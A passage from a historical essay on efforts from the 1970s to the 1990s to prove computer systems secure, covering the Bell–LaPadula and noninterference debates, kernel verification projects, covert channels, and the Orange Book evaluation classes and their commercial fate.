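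Others defended the model by saying that it included an unstated assumption, called tranquillity, that classifications do not change, at least while objects are in use. McLean answered that the 1976 report did not mention tranquillity, and that one of the report's own example rules, rule 11, broke it by letting subjects change an object's classification. Rushby could not find the word in the report either, but he noted that the theorems needing the property stated it formally without naming it. He also noticed that rule 11 forbade untrusted subjects to lower a classification. He considered this check essential to any real security, but Bell and LaPadula's definition of a secure system did not require it.

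Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, defended the model by comparing it to Newton's theory of gravity, which was useful for the solar system although it left out relativity and nuclear forces. He argued that the model covered three aspects of security and had never been presented as covering them all. Designers who did not want a rule like System Z's could add tranquillity, which he said was already in the first report of 1973. He distinguished a strong form, in which an object's classification never changes, from a weak form, in which it changes only when an authorized subject explicitly requests it.

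Bell also described a case in which a designer would want to downgrade everything. Soldiers observing the enemy from forward positions might carry a computer that they must make harmless before being captured. It would overwrite every file and then reclassify the empty files as Unclassified. A general ban on mass downgrading would rule out such a system. Bell also argued that if McLean's definition of security disagreed with the model's, that showed only that there were two definitions, as sometimes happens in mathematics. Under one textbook definition, both 2 and −2 are greatest common divisors of 4 and 6, while under another only 2 is.

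Both men seem to be largely right about the history. Bell was describing the 1973 report, and the 1976 report assumed tranquillity in some of its theorems but did not make it part of the definition of a secure system. On the substance, Bell's example supports McLean's argument more than his own. The soldiers' computer is secure because it overwrites the files before downgrading them, but Bell acknowledged that the model would not show the overwriting. A system that skipped this step and released the secrets would look the same in the model. A designer who knows what the system is for can tell the two apart, but then the assurance comes from the designer's judgement and not from the theorem. The 1973 report described a vending machine that returned every quarter a customer inserted after a nickel and never served the coffee. Bell and LaPadula called the machine "correct" in its operation but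 commercially unviable.

McLean went further and concluded that no definition based only on secure states could work. Bell objected that one example could not establish such a general claim, but the reason behind the example is general. A definition that applies to each state separately must allow a state in which Missions is Secret. It must also allow a state in which a file with the same contents is Unclassified and open to everyone, because another organisation might have had no reason to classify it. It therefore cannot rule out a system that jumps from the first state to the second.

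McLean proposed to judge each action as well as each state. An action could grant an access or change a level, for example, but not both. That rules out System Z, but two actions in sequence could still have a similar effect. One could lower Missions to Unclassified while nobody had it open, and the next could let the clerk read it if the table of permissions allowed this. McLean conceded that his version still allowed levels to change too easily. He suggested that researchers might do better to write a separate definition of security for each application than to keep looking for a single one.

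### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of the research institute SRI International had proposed a definition in 1982 based on what users could find out, rather than which files a program may open. Under this definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

For a system with several levels, the test compares two histories. Let α be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let purge(α) be the same sequence with the commands of everyone whose level user u's clearance does not dominate taken out. Write out(α, u, c) for what the system shows u if u gives command c after the sequence α. The system is secure if, for every u, α and c,

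out(α, u, c) = out(purge(α), u, c).

System Z fails this test. Suppose the planner writes "convoy leaves at 0400" in Missions, and the clerk then asks to read the file. System Z shows the clerk the sentence. If the planner's command were removed from the history, the clerk would see the file without that sentence. The outputs differ, so the planner's actions have affected what the clerk sees, regardless of how the file was labeled in between.

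The same test catches leaks that do not pass through any file. If the planner fills a shared disk, the clerk may be unable to save a document. This need not break any rule of the Bell–LaPadula model, because a designer may not have treated the remaining disk space as an object. But the clerk's failure to save reveals that someone else has been using the disk, and a Trojan horse could send a message by repeatedly filling and emptying it. Under noninterference, the designer has to prevent this to meet the definition, rather than look for such channels separately.

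This made the new definition less practical. The designer could give each level a fixed share of the disk, but some of that space would then sit unused while users at another level ran out. An officer's Unclassified reply to a Secret message would count as interference. So would the soldiers' emergency erasure if a Secret user started it, because Unclassified users could then open files that the system had previously refused them. Goguen and Meseguer's definition could be limited to particular commands, so a designer could exempt downgrading or erasure, but someone would then have to justify each exemption, much as with trusted subjects. Honeywell first used noninterference on a real system in LOCK, a secure computer with a hardware reference monitor. Critics whom MacKenzie and Pottinger quote complained that the approach required even more rigid controls and worsened "the conflict between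 security and functionality".

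## 1973–1985: Attempts to prove operating systems secure

Anderson's panel had expected a proved kernel to end up inside Multics. MITRE had already built its laboratory kernel on a PDP-11/45 minicomputer, in about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions by MacKenzie and Pottinger's count. But nobody built the Multics version. According to Lipner, the Air Force, Honeywell and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) were to share the cost, and some senior people in the Air Force believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The arrangement collapsed in 1976, early in the design. ARPA and the National Security Agency kept funding other projects, in which researchers found out how much of a useful operating system they could prove secure.

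MITRE's staff had checked the laboratory kernel's specifications by hand, but when they next tried to run Unix on it, the fit was so poor that they had to design another kernel. They wrote a formal specification for the new kernel but proved nothing about it, according to Landwehr (1981) in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, a survey for people about to build secure systems.

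### A specification without a system

In 1973 SRI International began to design the Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS, with money from the National Security Agency. The team wanted a general-purpose system, so they relied on capabilities rather than a security kernel, which has one model of security built into it. A capability is a token that carries an object's unique number and a list of what the holder may do with that object. To prevent forgery, the hardware would mark each capability with a tag that programs could not change. A program without the right capability could not reach the object.

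Neumann and Feiertag's *PSOS Revisited* explains that only two instructions could produce a capability. One created a capability with a new number and every right. The other copied an existing capability, keeping only the rights that also appeared on a list supplied by the program. Suppose the planner's program has a capability to read and write the file Missions, and makes a copy limited to reading. Whoever receives that copy may try to copy it again with the list "read, write", but the new copy will only allow reading, because "read" is the only right on both the list and the capability being copied. However many times a capability is copied, no copy can have more rights than the original.

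That is a short, complete proof of the design. It assumes that no other instruction on the machine can make or alter a ticket, and proving this for an actual computer would require reasoning about the hardware.

The team hoped to keep the other proofs manageable by dividing the system into 17 layers, with capabilities at the bottom and the program that interprets users' commands at the top. A module could depend only on modules in its own layer or below, so a prover could assume that the lower layers met their specifications. The full specification ran to 400 pages. In principle, the method could be used to prove that the specification met the security requirements, that the code met the specification, and that the compiler was correct.

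MacKenzie and Pottinger report much work on the first of these and some on the second. Neumann and Feiertag, who led the project, claim less for it. They mention "some simple illustrative proofs" and warn that it would be wrong to call PSOS a proven system. In their final report of 1980, the team had already suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because they had designed it so that somebody might one day prove both the design and the code. Ford Aerospace won a contract that year to develop the design further, with Honeywell as its partner. Landwehr records that the contract ended in May 1981, and he knew of no decision about building the system.

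### Two-fifths of a kernel

An ARPA-funded group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wrote a kernel that would let Unix run securely on a PDP-11, called the result UCLA Data Secure Unix, and set out to formally verify its code. According to Landwehr, the group believed that only verification of the lowest-level assembly code counted.

The UCLA kernel enforced only the basic controls on who held which capability. A program outside the kernel, the policy manager, could apply the Bell–LaPadula rules. This kept the kernel small, but certifiers would have had to trust the policy manager as well, so Landwehr advised caution in comparing the kernel's size with that of others. The finished prototype ran very slowly.

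The group verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel and then stopped. Landwehr thought the lack of a high-level specification had delayed them at first. They claimed to have shown that the whole kernel could be verified, given enough resources. That may have been true, but it assumed that the remaining code was no harder to verify than the part they had chosen. A proof of two-fifths of a kernel also gives a certifier much less than two-fifths of the assurance of a full proof, since an attacker needs only one mistake in the rest. A mistake there might let the attacker overwrite data on which the proved routines depend.

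### Kernels that cost half the machine

Two other projects aimed at systems that people could use. One was the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS), Ford Aerospace's attempt at a secure Unix, in which a program running on top of a kernel imitated Unix for the user. Ford borrowed SRI's specification language and tools. It planned to prove that the kernel's top-level specification was secure and, as a demonstration, to prove a few samples of code. Landwehr wrote that the proof of the specification had apparently succeeded and that the code demonstrations were done by hand.

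Ford had aimed for a system about half as fast as ordinary Unix, but the result was much slower than that. The program that imitated Unix repeated work the kernel had already done. Some observers blamed the PDP-11. The contract ended in December 1980.

The System Development Corporation based KVM on an IBM product that made one computer behave like several. Each security level would have its own imitation computer, or virtual machine, and a kernel would keep them apart. In early tests, KVM ran at about half the speed of the IBM product. Landwehr considered virtual machines the best available method for users who needed only isolation, but he thought such users were rare. Military staff, such as the officers answering Secret mail, wanted to move information between levels.

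Some of the slowness came from the effort to prove the kernels secure. *Verification Techniques*, a chapter highly critical of formal methods, describes designers who changed a kernel whenever the proof tools could not handle part of it. The tools tended to fail on the features that make a program efficient. The chapter concludes that a general-purpose secure kernel is infeasible at reasonable speed and cost. That was a fair description of the kernels of that period, but the general conclusion does not follow from the limits of their tools.

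### AUTODIN II

The most ambitious practical project was AUTODIN II, a network to carry Defense Department data of every classification. Switches would pass the data along in small blocks called packets, and a kernel in each switch would keep data of different classifications apart. In late 1976 a team led by Western Union won the contract with this plan. The losing team had proposed adding encryption to a network like the ARPANET, ARPA's existing research network.

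In its request for proposals, the government required a kernel, a formal specification and verification, without adequately defining any of them. According to a later article by Landwehr, quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger, the result included "a court fight over the definition of 'formal specification.'" A careful description in English might meet one definition, while another might require mathematical notation that a theorem prover could process, which is far more expensive to produce. Ford Aerospace, a subcontractor, wrote the code first and dealt with the specification and its partial verification "after the fact". This order is risky because people who derive a specification from finished code may copy the code's mistakes into it.

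AUTODIN II eventually passed its security tests. By then the programme, planned for two years, had taken four and a half, and the network had only four switching centres. On 2 April 1982 the deputy secretary of defense cancelled it in favour of a network based on the ARPANET. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1982) had recommended the change. Its members included Willis Ware and Gerald Popek, who had worked on the UCLA kernel.

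Verification was only one of the task force's reasons for preferring the ARPANET to AUTODIN II. The task force wrote that it had reached this preference without regard to the AUTODIN II programme's troubles. It liked the ARPANET's long record of use, its probably lower cost, and its larger number of switches, which would make the network harder to destroy. But it also considered the kernel a drawback of AUTODIN II. Disputes about what the security requirements meant had caused much of the delay. The kernel was large, which made it hard to verify, and each software change meant certifying it again. Engineers could not take measurements inside it when looking for faults. During a redesign, they had to give up a plan for more levels of message priority because the kernel did not support it.

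It also seemed likely that intelligence traffic would need end-to-end encryption, which the kernel was supposed to have made unnecessary. The switches would then handle only encrypted data, so certifiers would have much less reason to worry about the switches' software. But the computers at either end would still have to isolate their users from one another, and the task force acknowledged that nobody yet had trusted software for that.

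The task force had some sympathy for the National Security Agency's reviewers, who were expected to "prove the negative" by showing that no threat to the system existed. It wrote that security was always relative to some extent, and suggested asking instead whether the new system would be more secure than whatever people were already using. A certifier who accepted this test would no longer require a flawless system.

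### The project that finished

One early team did complete a code proof. The team verified the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of more than 4,000 lines for protecting data sent over a packet network, which is a narrower job than an operating system's. They used Gypsy, Donald Good's programming language, which came with its own proof tools.

MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate, based on this project, that a highly trained specialist could verify between two and six lines of code per working day. At 250 working days a year, the whole program would have taken one specialist between 2.7 and 8 years. For a kernel of 50,000 lines the same rates give:

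- at six lines a day, about 8,300 days, or 33 years of one person's work;
- at two lines a day, 25,000 days, or 100 years.

Proving a single kernel secure within five years would have required 7 to 20 specialists, and by the same estimate there were probably fewer than 200 altogether. A determined government could therefore have had one kernel proved, but Landwehr's survey listed 14 secure systems then under way. Proving all of the switch software in AUTODIN II, about 150,000 lines, would have taken 100 to 300 person-years.

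These figures hold only if a line in a large program is no harder to verify than a line in a small one, as Dijkstra had hoped. If the effort grew with the square of the length, a program 12.5 times as long would take about 156 times the work, and the 50,000-line kernel would need 420 to 1,250 person-years. With only one finished project, nobody could tell which assumption was closer to the truth.

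The tools added to the labour. Hunter (1981), in *The First Generation Gypsy Compiler*, described an attempt to write the routines that support a running Gypsy program in Gypsy itself, to reduce the amount of unverified code that verified programs relied on. But Gypsy had no way to refer to a memory address. The programmers wrote dummy function calls wherever they needed one, compiled the routine, and then replaced each call in the compiler's output with handwritten machine instructions. They needed so many of these patches that the job took longer than writing everything in assembly language would have. Hunter conceded that the programmers had essentially missed their goal.

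Landwehr called the available tools "research vehicles". He thought that in 1981 it was just about possible to prove a top-level specification, but not a substantial amount of code. Even so, he saw a benefit in trying, because it made designers think hard and produced documents in which other people could spot mistakes. Verification had exposed a few security flaws. He closed by advising developers to be sceptical, since many "modern" ideas did not yet work.

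### Can a right leak?

Better tools and more specialists would have sped up all of this work, but they could not have removed a limit that Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976. Their paper, *Protection in Operating Systems*, showed that no algorithm can decide for every system of access controls whether it is safe.

Their model starts from an access matrix, a table of rights like the one in the panel's reference monitor. Subjects also count as objects, so they have columns as well as rows. Users change the matrix through a fixed list of commands. A command first checks that certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out one or more of six elementary operations: enter a right in a cell, delete a right, create or destroy a subject, and create or destroy an object. For example:

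```
command grant_read(giver, friend, file)
    if "own" is in (giver, file)
    then enter "read" into (friend, file)
```

A right leaks if some sequence of commands can add it to a cell that did not already contain it. For example, an analyst might ask whether the clerk could ever gain "read" in the Missions column without help from the people trusted to grant it. The answer is easy to see with one command, but with 50, each harmless by itself, the shortest sequence that causes a leak might be extremely long, or there might be none.

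Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this question in every case. They proved this by showing that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of rules. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will halt.

In the imitation, each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the square becomes a "right" that the subject has over itself. The subject for the square the machine is reading also has a right over itself that represents the machine's current state. A right called "next" links each square to the one after it. The matrix below represents a tape with the symbols A, B and C, and a machine in state q that is reading the B.

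| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | A | next | |
| **s2** | | B, q | next |
| **s3** | | | C, end |

Suppose the machine has the rule "in state q, reading B, write D, move left and go into state p". The matching command checks that s1 has "next" over s2 and that s2 has both B and q over itself. It then replaces B and q with D and gives s1 the right p over itself. Every other rule becomes a similar command. If the machine runs past the square marked "end", a command creates a new subject as the next square.

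The commands can change the matrix only in the way the machine changes its tape. If h is the state in which the machine halts, the right h appears somewhere in the matrix exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether h leaks could therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

The imitation depends on features that a designer can leave out, such as commands that create subjects or objects. Without those commands, the tape cannot grow and the matrix can take only a finite number of forms, so an algorithm could in principle explore them all. This may still be hopeless in practice, since a matrix of ten subjects and ten objects with three possible rights has 8^100 forms, or about 2 × 10^90.

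The question also becomes decidable if each command performs only one elementary operation. The Turing machine construction then fails, because a single move of the machine needs several operations at once. Commands check only for the presence of rights, so deleting a right never helps an attacker, and one newly created subject can replace many. These facts limit the length of the shortest leak, so an algorithm needs to search only up to that length. But a system restricted in this way could not create a file and make its creator the owner in one step.

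MacKenzie and Pottinger quote the paper's conclusion that there is "no hope of finding an algorithm" to certify an arbitrary configuration of an arbitrary protection system. This rules out a universal certifying program, but it does not rule out a proof that a particular system is safe, just as Turing's theorem does not rule out a proof that the division routine ends whenever y is greater than zero. Designers can choose commands they know how to reason about, as the PSOS team did when it allowed only two instructions for making capabilities. The theorem also does not explain why the UCLA group stopped at 40 percent, since the group was working on proofs for one kernel and did not need a method that worked for all of them.

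### Covert channels

The 1976 theorem concerns the spread of access rights. MacKenzie and Pottinger treat it as an answer to a problem that Butler Lampson of Xerox raised in 1973, but Lampson was worried about the spread of information, which a system can leak even when it controls rights correctly. He imagined a customer of a computer service who wants to be sure that the service's programs cannot pass on the customer's data. His paper introduced the term "covert channel" to the open literature, though people working on military systems already knew of such channels.

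A file lock can serve as a covert channel. Most systems stop anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. The Trojan horse in the planner's program, running at Secret, may read the clerk's Unclassified file Notes but may not write to it. It opens Notes for reading to send a 1 and leaves the file alone to send a 0. The clerk's program tries to write to Notes at agreed times, and reads a refusal as 1 and a success as 0. Both programs have obeyed the no-read-up rule and the \*-property. Specialists call this a storage channel because the lock briefly stores a digit, although its designers never thought of it as storage.

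A timing channel sends information by varying when something happens. Suppose only the planner's and the clerk's programs are running, and they share one processor. The Trojan horse keeps the processor busy until a chosen time, and the clerk's program checks the clock when its turn comes. If the clerk's program can distinguish 16 starting times, each turn conveys four binary digits. On a real system, other users' programs also affect the delay, so the sender may have to repeat the message or use an error-correcting code.

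Designers could close both channels, but the fixes had drawbacks. They could give Secret readers a separate copy of Notes, so that reading it never held up the clerk, but the copies would take up space and could fall out of date. They could also give each of the four grades a fixed quarter of the processor's time, like the fixed shares of disk space under noninterference, but three-quarters of that time would go unused whenever only the Secret users were busy.

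When users share a resource, what one of them can get depends on what the others are using, and a Trojan horse can use that dependence to send a signal. Giving each user a fixed share removes the signal, but it also brings back the idle time that time-sharing was invented to avoid. Faster proof tools could show that a system with fixed shares had no such channel, but they would not eliminate the idle time.

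The KVM team concluded that in practice they could at best reduce covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths", meaning information could leak only slowly. The acceptable rate depends on the secret. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes almost four and a half hours to leak through a channel that carries one bit per second. A 56-bit key for the encryption standard that the US government adopted in 1977 takes less than a minute, and might decrypt thousands of pages.

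MacKenzie and Pottinger contrast the computer security specialists with the National Security Agency's codemakers, who had usually been content with a very low probability that an enemy would break a code. Bell and LaPadula had wanted certainty. But the builders of secure systems accepted a limited rate of leakage through covert channels, so they had given up the claim of flawlessness there before any of them had finished proving a kernel. Engineers can estimate the rate of a known channel fairly well, but their estimates leave out channels that nobody has noticed.

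## 1979–1999: The Orange Book drops proof of code, then high assurance

By the late 1970s the US Defense Department had spent years paying contractors to build secure operating systems, but the work had produced little that people could use every day. Stephen Walker, who took charge of the department's computer security policy in 1978, tried a different approach. The department would publish criteria, computer manufacturers would build commercial products to meet them, and government evaluators would grade the results. According to Lipner, manufacturers disliked this less than building to government specifications. Under this approach, however, they would pay for high assurance only if they thought customers would buy it.

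Walker proposed putting the evaluators in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President to stop Walker. The Computer Security Center opened inside the NSA in 1981, with Roger Schell as its deputy director. Its criteria became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover.

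### How proof of code disappeared

Grace Nibaldi of MITRE had already drafted a detailed scheme. Nibaldi (1979), in *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems*, defined seven levels of protection, numbered 0 to 6. Up to level 3, evaluators would rely mainly on tests. Above that, the levels differed mostly in how far proof had to reach:

- Level 4: developers prove that the system's top-level specification satisfies a model of security.
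- Level 5: they also prove that the source code, the program as people write it, satisfies the specification.
- Level 6: they also check the object code, the machine instructions that the compiler produces, and formally verify the hardware that security depends on.

Nibaldi described the risk that would remain at each level. At level 4, a coding mistake could still make a correctly designed system insecure. At level 5, "software ceases to be a weakness of the system", and hardware becomes the greater threat. At level 6, the most likely cause of a leak would be a failure by the people who vet the users and guard the building.

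Level 5 was close to what Peters had asked for in 1967, though Nibaldi did not promise perfection. Developers only had to limit covert channels to a rate that suited the threat. Nobody had a formal model of denial of service, in which one user stops others from getting their work done, so evaluators would have to rely on tests. Nibaldi placed level 5 at the state of the art "and somewhat beyond", and did not expect verification to reach level 6 in the 1980s.

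Walker said in 1980 that the spread of trusted systems depended more on progress in verification than on anything else. But specialists were still verifying only a few lines of code a day, and the first public draft of the Orange Book, in May 1982, reflected this. It had a class A1, "verified design", and above it a class A2, "verified implementation", which roughly combined Nibaldi's two highest levels. The drafters named a real or planned system as an example of every class above the lowest except A2, which they called well beyond the state of the art for practical systems.

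A2 stayed in the drafts until January 1983. Schaefer writes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that he and his colleagues at the Center then took it out because they saw no sense in defining a class that nobody could meet and that they would have to rewrite if code proof ever became practical. The version they published in August 1983 had only a short section on what might lie "beyond class A1".

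Many people expected A2 to come back. *A Stab at A2 Criteria*, an NSA paper written after the Orange Book, outlined requirements for proof of source code and for development in a secure environment, to make it harder to plant a flaw. But the Center never added the class. Schaefer recalls that at least one government customer asked for an A2 product anyway, so that it would not become obsolete.

### The ladder of classes

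The drafters argued over whether to use ranked grades. Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed that developers choose requirements from a menu to suit each application. Schell objected that military procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare technical designs, so they needed a short list of grades in strict order. Schell won the argument, and another member of the group, Dan Edwards, suggested letters and numbers for the grades, modelled on bond ratings.

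The Orange Book's rating scale distinguishes discretionary controls, which let users decide who may open their files, from mandatory controls, which users cannot override. The Bell–LaPadula rules against reading up and writing down are mandatory controls.

| Class | Main additions | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (the system failed to reach a higher class) | – |
| C1 | Logins and discretionary controls | Unix |
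| C2 | A record of what each user does | RACF, an IBM security add-on |
| B1 | Classification labels and some mandatory controls | GCOS |
| B2 | Mandatory controls throughout, a formal model of the policy, limits on covert channels | Multics |
| B3 | Security code kept apart from everything else | The Multics kernel that nobody finished |
| A1 | A formal specification, with proof that it satisfies the model | SCOMP, KVM, KSOS |
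| A2 (dropped) | Proof that the source code satisfies the specification | None |

An A1 system had the same functions as a B3 system and differed only in the assurance required. Its developers had to write a formal top-level specification and use proof tools endorsed by the Center to show that the specification satisfied the security model. They also had to search the specification for covert channels and protect the product from tampering during delivery. But they needed only informal evidence, such as a careful comparison, that the code matched the specification.

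Researchers had also adopted more modest terms. Schaefer writes that they stopped calling systems "secure" and began calling them "trusted" because of covert channels and other unsolved problems. They also replaced the security kernel with the "trusted computing base", meaning all the hardware and software that protection depends on. Anderson's panel had wanted a mechanism small enough to analyse completely, but the Orange Book called for one simple enough, because its drafters had learned that small programs are not always simple. In Schaefer's view, the new term was so vague that in practice people gave up the requirement for simplicity as well.

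The Department of Defense (1985) also left the decision to use a rated product to whoever was responsible for the installation, so a rating alone was not an approval. The Common Criteria later did the same.

### Boyer and Moore against Neumann

Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem-proving programs, attacked the compromise in 1985. They wrote that nobody should trust a program with a verified design until someone had shown that the running program matched that design. They especially distrusted products where one team wrote the code while an unrelated team wrote the specifications and proved them secure. The government was paying for several such projects, and some people defended them by saying that the government at least got better documentation, but Boyer and Moore called this a "travesty of mathematical proof".

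Peter Neumann, who had led the work on PSOS, thought it was sensible to prove a system's design. Proving everything from the hardware to the application would take so long that the system would have changed by the end, and vendors were already three or four versions ahead of the evaluators. Code proofs were also irrelevant if the specification was wrong, so he wanted to start with the specification. He expected that trying to prove it would reveal its flaws, but not that it would establish that the system was correct.

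Neumann's argument is a good one for designers, because a failed proof can expose a mistake while it exists only on paper and is easy to fix. The argument is less useful to a certifier, who has a finished program to approve and wants to know what a successful proof establishes about it. On that question Boyer and Moore were right, and experience at the System Development Corporation supported them. Its programmers at first could not understand the formal specifications, so the company gave the formal work to a separate team of mathematicians. But the code was finished before the specification, and the mathematicians derived the specification from the code, so their proof could hardly have guided the code's design.

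Evaluators had to judge everything below the specification largely by how developers had produced it. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) gave the example of two identical products. If developers with top-secret clearances wrote one in a guarded building and documented it at length, it would probably receive a much higher assurance rating than the other, even though it was no more secure. According to the report, there was no practical alternative, because a complete proof, from the policy down to the compiler's output, was beyond the technology of the time. An A1 rating therefore combined a proof about the design with evidence that the developers had taken care over the code.

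### Four attempts at A1

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) began as part of the cancelled plan for a Multics kernel. In 1985 it became the first system with an A1 rating. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and users also had to trust about 10,000 lines outside it. The endorsed proof tools were slow and could not process all of a complex specification, so the team did much of the analysis by hand.

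Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of these machines and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would attract at most 5 percent more customers than a B3 rating, or one or two more machines on sales of 30. Honeywell did no more formal work and aimed for B3.

The System Development Corporation had more success with BLACKER, a set of devices to protect data on the Defense Data Network. To avoid another race between specification and code, the company taught the programmers the formal notation and trained the proof team in the programming tools. The proof team then read everyone's design documents, and later the code, and found problems early. On average, the team wrote and proved each specification about three times before it was detailed enough without being too hard to prove.

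Work on BLACKER began in 1984, and it received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. The design proof used the Bell–LaPadula model and covered BLACKER's access controls but not its communications security, the traditional work of the NSA's codemakers. This was a large omission for a device that protected a network. The team had no example of a formal specification for communications security and judged that proving both parts would be beyond the state of the art.

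The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) never sold the security kernel it developed for its VAX computers. It conceived the kernel in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but began full trials with outside users only in late 1989. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, and DEC did not try to prove the code. It did not even finish the formal top-level specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines.

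The trials went well, and the developers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but DEC cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, concluded that too few people would buy it. By then the VAX models it ran on were slow and expensive compared with DEC's newest ones. To save time, the developers had also left out support for Ethernet, the usual way to connect computers in a building, and potential customers complained. Proof does not explain all of the delay, since the kernel was ready for trials before its specification was complete.

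The best records of how much work high assurance took come from LOCK, the first project to use noninterference on a real system. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) uses time sheets that the government contract required LOCK's developers to keep from 1987 to 1992. According to *TCSEC* (Smith, 2013), work on LOCK's trusted computing base took 211,000 hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 105 person-years.

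Smith sorted the flaws in multilevel security that the team found by the activity that exposed them, and compared this with the hours spent on each. The activities were:

- writing the system's requirements;
- writing the formal design;
- comparing the design, item by item, with the source code;
- running the proof checker on the design; and
- ordinary debugging and testing.

The consistency checks often exposed flaws in specifications, designs or running software. The team then corrected every affected document and repeated the analysis, which helps explain why the work took so many hours.

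Formal work looked less effective in a separate study of the Standard Mail Guard, a system built on LOCK to pass electronic mail between classified and less classified networks. For 90 days the developers counted all the flaws they found, and the testers found far more than the assurance team did. Most of a mail system's faults have nothing to do with secrecy, so this difference does not mean that the assurance work failed. Smith compared formal assurance to a dog trained to sniff out drugs, which finds only what it looks for. He added that a team that attends only to the properties it can prove will end up with an unusable system.

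Schell told Smith that these figures looked nothing like those from BLACKER, and concluded that the LOCK team had not followed the A1 process correctly. Smith disagreed and pointed out that Schell had no documents to support the comparison. Without similar records from other A1 projects, it is hard to know how typical LOCK was.

LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation either. Its developers had expected the NSA to pay for one, but the agency was not prepared to do so. The NSA used the mail guard anyway because it accepted the developers' argument that the system was secure. According to Cryptosmith's *LOCK*, a page on Smith's website, military command centres received a couple of dozen systems. The page also traces an access control in SELinux, a set of security additions to Linux, back to LOCK. This control ties permissions to the program a user is running.

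### "C2 by '92"

The Center's staff had assumed that manufacturers would start at C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then move on to the classes that mattered for multilevel security. The staff nicknamed B1 "training wheels". But by 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed evaluations at B2 or above.

The Center then concentrated on the bottom of the ladder. A policy issued in 1987 required government agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the Center promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". The idea was to guarantee demand, so that manufacturers would submit more products. They did, although the peak came in 1994 and 1995, when the Center completed 28 evaluations. Lipner counted 76 between 1984 and 1998:

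| Class | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

Even these numbers overstate how many different products the programme evaluated, because they include repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product. Smith followed government security evaluations in several countries up to 2006 and found that hardly any products had changed their assurance level.

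Lipner considers "C2 by '92" a success on its own terms, because nearly every commercial operating system available to government buyers came to have a C2 rating. But the Orange Book never intended class C for computers that serve users with different clearances. A rating could also depend on conditions that few buyers would accept. In 1996 Microsoft's Windows NT met C2 only on a computer with no network connection and its floppy disk drives disabled.

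### Why high assurance did not sell

Evaluations were slow partly because the Orange Book's wording was unclear. Its drafters thought they had written precisely, but they often disagreed with each other when evaluators asked them what a phrase meant. The evaluators therefore began to issue formal interpretations, which served as precedents. Schaefer says that an interpretation could take weeks, months or years, and that it always seemed to add a requirement instead of clarifying one, a problem known as "criteria creep". A manufacturer might have to stop in the middle of a design to wait for an interpretation that would decide its next step.

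Manufacturers also complained that many evaluators were recent graduates with less experience than the developers they were judging. Evaluators and manufacturers argued on an electronic forum that gathered more than 2,500 entries. In a 1988 entry, one participant defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

IBM's RACF, the draft's example of a C2 product, received only a C1 rating in 1984. Insiders disagree about why. Lipner remembers discussion of RACF's failure to keep data from deleted files out of new ones. Schaefer says the problem was that RACF let IBM's customers turn off the record of users' actions, an option they wanted for speed.

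KVM, an example for A1, would have done worse. Its kernel could not detect what individual users did inside each virtual machine, so it lacked controls that even C1 required. Schaefer thinks it would have received a D despite its design and assurance. Some European governments objected to how the ladder tied strong assurance to a long list of functions, which left no suitable class for a simple device with a thorough proof. They also suspected that the functions made A1 systems too large to prove easily.

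By the time evaluators finished, manufacturers were usually selling a later version of the product, and sometimes the hardware was obsolete. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which high-assurance products were late and expensive, so customers bought ordinary ones, and the lower sales pushed high-assurance prices up further. Even government agencies asked for strong security in their requests for proposals, then weakened or waived the requirement. One procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system because only Multics had that rating, so requiring it would be anticompetitive. Schaefer could not persuade the Center's own director to use a product that the Center had evaluated.

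The government also restricted the market through export controls. DEC's managers called the controls on B3 and A1 operating systems "extremely onerous" and expected them to reduce sales even to close NATO allies. Officials had a reason for the controls, since foreign governments with secure computers would be harder to spy on. They also restricted the export of the endorsed proof tools. Walker complained that the Center had made the tools' developers spend their energy converting them to run on Multics, just as everyone else was moving to smaller machines, and had then limited who could use the tools.

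The move to workstations weakened the original reason for security kernels. In 1972, Anderson's panel had predicted that computers would become cheap enough for each user to have one, although it thought people would still need secure systems to share data. By 1990 many users had their own workstations. DEC's managers admitted that the company was about to offer a secure time-sharing system "in a world that had largely moved to work stations". The remaining problem was how to connect the machines safely, and the old models did not fit it well. For example, BLACKER's designers could not always tell which parts of a network were subjects and which were objects.

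Commercial customers did not make up for the small military market, because they had no clearances and classifications for mandatory controls to enforce. Banks worried more about someone altering a payment than reading it. They wanted the functions of class C and did not mind its low assurance.

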